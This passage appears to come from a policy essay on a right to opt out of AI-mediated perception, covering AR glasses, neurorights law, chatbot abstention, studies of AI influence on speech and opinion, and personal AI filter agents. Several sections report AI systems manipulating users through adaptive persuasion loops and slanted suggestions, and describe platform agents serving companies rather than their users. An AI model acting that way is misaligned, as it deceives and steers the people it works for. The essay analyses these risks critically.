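Other people's devices can change how someone looks to them, even if that person has never worn one. O'Hagan and colleagues describe software that guesses strangers' politics and shows supposed Republicans wearing red caps. They also cite a legal scholar's worry that wearers could make a person look ridiculous or naked. The stranger can't turn the alteration off and may never find out about it.

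O'Hagan and colleagues raise the idea of "consent to augment", which is attractive but hard to put into practice. To apply a stranger's refusal, glasses would have to recognise the stranger, which means comparing every passing face with a list of people who have refused. A simpler rule would forbid devices from altering how identifiable people look or sound unless those people have agreed. It could exempt changes applied to everyone alike, such as making all voices louder or blurring all faces.

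Removing things from a wearer's view can harm bystanders too. Rosenberg imagines a city that shows people in smart glasses a construction fence in place of a homeless encampment. Wearers who might have helped the people in the tents or voted for a shelter would not see them, and the people in the tents could not change that by giving up smart glasses themselves.

Sometimes the bystander wants others to see the alteration. In another example from O'Hagan and colleagues, someone adds a virtual rainbow to their appearance to support LGBTQ+ people, and other wearers choose not to see it. They call this arguably censorship, and suggest that people might have to see some augmentations as if they were real. That would conflict with a right to leave AI mediation. Hiding the rainbow from everyone would be censorship if a government did it, but the right to leave should take priority here because anyone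 without glasses misses the rainbow anyway.

### Laws written for the brain

Neurorights laws, which are related to cognitive liberty, mostly protect information collected from the brain. In October 2021, Chile amended its constitution to require special protection for brain activity and the information it yields. The amendment also requires, more broadly, that technological development respect people's physical and mental integrity.

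Chile's Supreme Court applied the amendment in August 2023. Guido Girardi, a former senator, had bought the American company Emotiv's Insight headband, which records the brain's electrical activity. Emotiv stored his recordings in its cloud, and his free licence didn't let him export them. The company replied that he had accepted its terms and that it used only anonymised data for research. The court held that buying and using a device isn't consent to scientific research, which requires specific permission. It ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data and told the health and customs authorities to assess the device, but it didn't grant his request to suspend sales.

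The ruling offers little to someone who wants to leave altered perception, because the headband recorded Girardi's brain without changing what he saw or heard. The amendment's wording on mental integrity is broad enough to cover glasses that alter what a person sees, but a court would have to apply it to them. In *Neuroderechos en Chile*, the Chilean scholars Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri criticise both the reform and the ruling, and describe a more detailed neurorights bill as still pending.

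UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. *The Ethics of Neurotechnology*, a brochure from the UK, Canadian and German National Commissions for UNESCO, defines neurotechnologies as tools that can "measure, analyse or influence the human nervous system". This presumably means influence more direct than that of ordinary sights and sounds, since the definition would otherwise include every television. Ordinary display glasses and earphones would therefore fall outside it. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, the Recommendation addresses companies as well as states but isn't legally binding.

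Rosenberg's proposals go further because they concern what a device does to its wearer. The main one is a ban on feedback loops in which an AI system tries to influence someone, detects the reaction, adjusts its tactics and tries again. In Rosenberg's example, a man in a café overhears a virtual couple praising their new car. They talk more about the engine because his face showed interest when they mentioned it. Rosenberg would also stop companies from keeping records of wearers' behaviour, limit their use of emotional data, and require visible marks on sponsored objects. In an article for Big Think, Rosenberg called for a "right to experiential authenticity", so that people could tell genuine experiences from paid promotion.

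The ban would need careful wording, since a good language tutor also watches for confusion and tries another explanation. It could be limited to cases where the system pursues a goal the wearer didn't choose. These rules would make the device safer to wear, but none of them would give the wearer a way to leave AI-mediated perception.

O'Hagan and colleagues propose something closer to a right to leave. They call it perceptual autonomy, a right to control what one perceives and who may alter it. It would cover any device, whether or not it reads the brain. They present it as a starting point for debate and acknowledge the view that courts could instead apply existing rights to the new technology. Freedom of thought is an obvious candidate, but a court would first have to decide when altering what people see interferes with their thought. A product rule requiring a physical off control could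 avoid that question, because an inspector would only have to check whether pressing it removed the overlays.

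## Personal AI filters and refusing contact with AI

People who turn off their AI glasses can still receive a persuasive AI-written email or hear a friend repeat what a chatbot said. If AI came to persuade far better than people do, leaving one channel at a time might not be enough. One proposal for that case is to avoid all contact with language models, and another is to have a personal AI screen everything else before its user sees it.

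Personal AI filters and refusing contact with AI are mostly precautions for now. In the persuasion experiments, AI was modestly more persuasive than expert humans, and most of its effect faded within a year.

### Never talking to a language model

In online discussions of AI safety, a few people are committed to defending abstention from chatbots. They complain that debates about how much to use chatbots tend to overlook the option of not using them at all. They say that talking to a language model may bring large benefits, but that nobody is obliged to seek them and people can abstain without withdrawing from society.

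Their reasoning comes from computer security, where careful engineers fix a vulnerability before anyone exploits it. Even if current models seldom deceive people on purpose, someone who thinks through every decision with a chatbot has created an opening that a later, more manipulative model could exploit.

Less worried chatbot users say they will stop when the models become dangerous. People who refuse to use chatbots answer that by then these users will have spent years talking to increasingly persuasive systems and may no longer judge the danger well. This is a good argument for deciding in advance, but users can do this without abstaining completely. For example, a user could set a date to review the habit with a friend who doesn't use chatbots.

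Many people already don't use chatbots, though few seem to avoid them for this reason. Lee (2026), in *AI 챗봇 안 쓰는 미국 성인 51%, 거절인가 밀려남인가*, reports on a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 American adults. Fifty-one percent never used chatbots, and 67 percent of them thought they were unlikely to start within a year. The most common major reason was lack of interest, cited by 60 percent, according to *Pew finds privacy and accuracy concerns keep many adults off AI chatbots* (2026).

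Lee warns against counting all non-users as refusers. In a large South Korean survey, about a quarter of non-users aged 60 or over said they didn't know how to use generative AI, so a right to refuse it would not help them.

Some young people refuse AI together with their friends. *Gen Z Is Turning Against AI in an Incredible Way* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Sharon Freystaetter, who left a Silicon Valley job over ethical concerns. She thinks everyone in her immediate circle avoids AI, except friends in computer science who are "essentially mandated to use it". Such a group escapes much of the collective trap that keeps students on TikTok, but it can't change what employers want. Lee cites an analysis by the consultancy PwC in which job advertisements asking for specific AI skills offered 62 percent more pay on average. Those are probably different kinds of jobs, so any one abstainer gives up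 less than that gap.

### What abstainers pick up from other people

Someone who never opens a chatbot still encounters AI in search summaries and ranked feeds. *You can stop using AI* (Vargas, 2026) describes a British survey in which people were deliberately limiting their use of AI, but most thought avoiding exposure to it was difficult or impossible. Even a person who blocked every AI feature would still talk to people who hadn't blocked them.

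Researchers have measured AI's effect on other people's speech most closely in vocabulary. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, since expanded), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues searched 737,083 hours of largely unscripted podcast conversation for words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve". To estimate how often people would have said each word without ChatGPT, they combined the frequencies of other words whose use had followed the same trend before its release.

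In science and technology podcasts, the use of "delve" rose to about 44 percent above that estimate 13 to 18 months after the release. It later fell to 15 percent below it, after the word had become known as a sign of AI writing and newer models had begun to use it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) found that in a smaller collection of podcasts, the use of 20 words typical of AI rose by about 23 percent on average, while the use of their synonyms barely changed. The paper leaves open whether AI caused the rise.

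Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent of the time. Only 3 percent had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

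People pick up words from each other at similar rates, and saying "mug" is harmless. The evidence also doesn't cover people who avoid AI, since everyone in the experiment had talked to the chatbot and many of the podcasters had probably used ChatGPT. To show how a word could spread further, Yakura and colleagues simulated a network of people who copy their neighbours, with one well-connected source that never changes its word. The word reached people who had no contact with the source. This is plausible, because fashions spread the same way, but it depends on people copying each other in real life as the simulation assumes they do.

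AI can also affect people who only know that it is around. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) calls such effects "LLM Spillover" and predicts that some people will avoid phrases that sound like a chatbot. Someone who abstains from AI may therefore still change how they speak because of it, for example by no longer saying "delve".

Changes to the opinions in a text matter more than changes to its vocabulary. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote essays on a question that invited them to take a side. Heavy use of a language model raised the share of essays that stayed neutral by 68.9 percent. If 30 essays in 100 would have been neutral without AI, about 51 would be neutral with it. Someone who abstains from AI but reads such texts could conclude that other people care less about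 an issue than those people actually do. The comparison involved only about 70 people, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

The strict form of abstention addresses indirect influence by avoiding people who use language models. Suppose chatbots shift their users' views on some issue by 10 points, half of an abstainer's friends use them, and the abstainer adopts a fifth of the average shift among all their friends. The abstainer then moves by 10 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1 point. Ordinary abstention already removes the 10-point direct effect. The strict form would remove the remaining point, but the abstainer would lose half their friends. Some influence could still reach the abstainer through the other half, who would have friends of their own who use AI.

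Strict abstention could make sense only if AI produced ideas so infectious that people passed them on at nearly full strength. Some abstainers reject it because they want to persuade other people to stop using AI, which requires talking to them.

### An AI that works for its user

A personal filter could check messages from friends as well as companies, so it could reduce indirect influence without ending friendships. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue in detail for AI agents that serve only their users. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks, such as searching or shopping, with little supervision, and the researchers expect them to take over most of what people now do online, including choosing what to read.

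A large platform that controls an agent can decide both what its users see and how the agent describes it to them. After years of conversations, the agent would know them "like a close friend" while still serving the company. Kapoor and colleagues call this a platform agent. Their alternative, an agent advocate, would run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud and would have no duties to a platform.

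An agent advocate could visit social networks for its user and bring back only what the user wanted. The user could read friends' posts from four networks in one list, without any company's ranking or advertisements. The agent could also connect people on different messaging services in a single group chat, so the user would lose less by leaving one of the services.

Kapoor and colleagues name three conditions for this, including broad public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own. A small firm that builds its filter on a large company's model depends on that company, which could change its strategy or forbid uses that reduce its revenue. They want democracies to fund public alternatives, partly because good agents may need more computing power than a home device has.

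Agents also need open standards for working together safely, including credentials that show what model an agent runs on, what it can do and who answers for its actions. The last condition is market regulation, because platforms will try to block agents that deprive them of advertising revenue. Regulators could forbid such blocking and make sure users can take their data to another provider.

Regulation looks like the most urgent of these for anyone who wants to leave AI mediation. If platforms were allowed to shut out personal filters, those filters would be as fragile as the Los Angeles schools' block on Google's AI summaries.

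Kapoor and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty to its user, and that a company could start with agent advocates and later turn them into platform agents. If a company did this, public models would let someone else offer the old service, but they would not help with an agent that was never loyal.

### A new mediator

Someone who adopts a personal AI filter replaces one AI mediator with another, though this can still be a large improvement. On Pettit's account of domination, a filter does not dominate its user if it follows the user's instructions and the user can dismiss it, just as locking an alcoholic's drinks cupboard at his own request does not dominate him. If the maker can change the instructions at will, the user is dominated even if the maker never does so, like a slave with a kind master.

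A filter's influence would be hard for its user to notice. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a study in which people wrote about such issues with AI suggestions. According to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*, those who saw slanted suggestions moved closer to the AI's position than people who worked alone, by almost half a point on a five-point scale. Even people who used none of the suggestions shifted. Three quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", so a user's feeling that a filter is fair is poor evidence that it is fair.

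A list of everything the filter has hidden would be a better check. Suppose it hides 500 posts a week, and the user would have wanted a tenth of them. If the user spends ten minutes a week opening 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent.

Slanted summaries are harder to catch, because nothing is missing from the list. The user could compare some summaries with the originals, or ask another company's AI to summarise the same articles. But agreement between the two models would prove little, because they might share the same slant. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that different models changed people's writing in similar ways. A filter that can block and warn but not rewrite is safer, since the user then reads other people's actual words.

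Replacing a filter is also difficult because the new one would have to learn which relatives matter to the user and which jokes are welcome. Kapoor and colleagues expect this kind of knowledge to make an agent harder to leave than a website. Written instructions, such as "show my sister's messages first", would be easy to move and inspect, but a profile the system had built from years of behaviour would be hard to move or inspect. A user who wants to be able to leave should therefore prefer a filter that works mainly from instructions.

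### Telling manipulation from argument

Optimists about personal filters argue that if a manipulator's AI can predict that a message will mislead someone, an equally capable AI on the recipient's side can predict it too. It could then block the message or add a warning. Such a filter should work well against impersonation, threats and false claims. It could also check the many factual claims that helped AI persuade people in the experiments.

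Conversations about values are harder to filter. Suppose someone's AI drafts ten natural-sounding messages in favour of a political cause and sends the most persuasive. If messages are scored by how strongly they push readers towards the cause, and ordinary messages average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the best of ten will score about 1.54 on average. About 6 percent of ordinary messages score at least that high, so a single one doesn't prove that an AI selected it. Five ordinary messages would average 1.54 or more by chance only about three times in 10,000, so a filter could notice the campaign. But a friend who sincerely believes in the cause would also send five messages that push the same way.

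A personal AI filter would need to know which ways of changing someone's mind are good in order to tell a friend from a manipulator. The cryptographer Wei Dai suggests in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a series of forum notes, that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it can reach reliable answers. Dai thinks this could take decades.

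That may be too demanding a standard to apply to every filter, since spotting a forged bank letter doesn't require a theory of philosophy. It is still a serious objection to letting a filter judge moral and political arguments, because a cautious filter might treat any unexpected change of mind as a sign of manipulation. If a woman gave up a lifelong political belief after careful thought, her friends' filters might hold back her message explaining why. On moral and political questions, a filter should let the message through and at most add a note.

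### Sealing other people in

Parents and leaders can use the tools that screen what reaches them to screen what reaches other people too. Suppose a pastor asks an AI how his congregation can keep its faith through a period of rapid change. The AI recommends content filters, lessons that prepare children to resist doubt, and software that checks the children's messages for signs of doubt. The congregation follows the advice, and its beliefs stay the same from then on.

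Raising children in a closed community takes constant work today. Parents have to review books and films, find like-minded families and often accept inferior teaching materials. AI could supply thousands of enjoyable novels that fit a family's values, and a tutor that teaches calculus very well but never mentions evolution. Children from closed communities now often end up with worse jobs because of their isolation, and that disadvantage would shrink if AI did most of the work. In the most extreme version, medicine also keeps the same elders alive and in charge for centuries. The argument doesn't depend on this, because isolation during childhood is enough to cause the harm.

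The freedom to replace a personal AI filter protects users from its maker, but it also lets them choose a filter that never contradicts them. Some people, if they thought carefully, would want their beliefs to respond to evidence. But many value a central belief more than any general principle about how to form beliefs, and they would switch to another AI if theirs challenged that belief.

Adults are entitled to filter what they see, even if their choice is unwise. A mother who blocks sceptical websites on her own phone is using a right to leave, but if she blocks them on her 16-year-old daughter's phone, she is deciding what someone else may find out. Whether a filter serves that right or restricts someone therefore depends on who asked for it and who can turn it off. Adults can be restricted too, for instance by a controlling partner who manages the household's devices.

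Parents have to decide for young children. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child respects their role in guiding a child's beliefs, but ties it to the child's "evolving capacities", and it also gives children a right to seek and receive information. American courts have given parents more authority. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, objected that the court had not considered what the children wanted. Amish teenagers could still talk to a neighbour or walk into a library, but a filter built into a teenager's phone, earphones and glasses could control what they see and hear even there.

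### A right to re-enter

A right to leave does not help people whose channels someone else has closed, but a right to re-enter would let them reopen those channels, as well as any they had closed themselves.

People raised behind a filter may not know what to ask for, so the right would have to take effect without a request. Filters that parents set up could end when the child turns 18, unless the child chose to keep them. Before then, the filter should not be able to hide its existence, and older children should be able to reach a doctor, a helpline and a public library whatever their parents had blocked. Device makers could build in these limits, although a determined parent could buy a device without them.

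Even a well-enforced right would leave much of the isolation in place. Someone who has heard for 18 years that the outside world is dangerous may well keep the filter. Another person may want to look but fear losing their family and home, which no filter setting can prevent. Somewhere to stay would help that person more than access to information.

People who leave by choice get little protection against a moment of weakness if they can reverse their exit instantly. A waiting period, like the one for cancelling a gambling exclusion early, would suit someone who has sworn off chatbots. An irreversible lifetime ban would be worse for information than for betting, since nobody can know what they will need to find out in 20 years.

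Returning should also be as easy as possible. A service could keep a person's contacts and archive while they are away, and it shouldn't require them to accept personalised ranking to return.

### Losing a say over the future

While some people avoid contact with AI, others go on making decisions. One view in online discussions of AI safety is that the people who are easiest to manipulate will in effect drop out of shaping the future during a period of rapid AI progress. They might return later if governments still looked after their interests, but some choices made in the meantime could be impossible to reverse.

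The reply is that a temporary withdrawal can protect the judgement that makes having a say worthwhile. People fighting for money or votes tend to adopt whatever beliefs help them win. If trusted AI agents could look after their interests for a while, these people could work out in peace what they actually want, then return and act on it.

This plan depends on loyal agents, which Kapoor and colleagues say nobody can yet guarantee. Rivals who withdraw to think may also lose the chance to agree to treat each other fairly. They might agree to this while neither knows who will come out ahead, but not if one has become far more powerful by the time they return. They may also have trouble trusting each other, since neither can tell whether the other has been manipulated in the meantime. And isolation can make judgement worse, because a group that never has to compete or argue with outsiders may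 not discover its own mistakes.

These problems all grow with time, which is a reason to keep withdrawals short, with a fixed end, and to maintain some ties to public life throughout. An abstainer could lose touch with the news, like the people who left Facebook, and would need another source, such as a printed newspaper or a public meeting. They could keep voting on paper. A town council that planned to replace its last staffed office with a chatbot could be required to write to offline residents before deciding, since they would have the most to lose and would otherwise be the last to hear of it.
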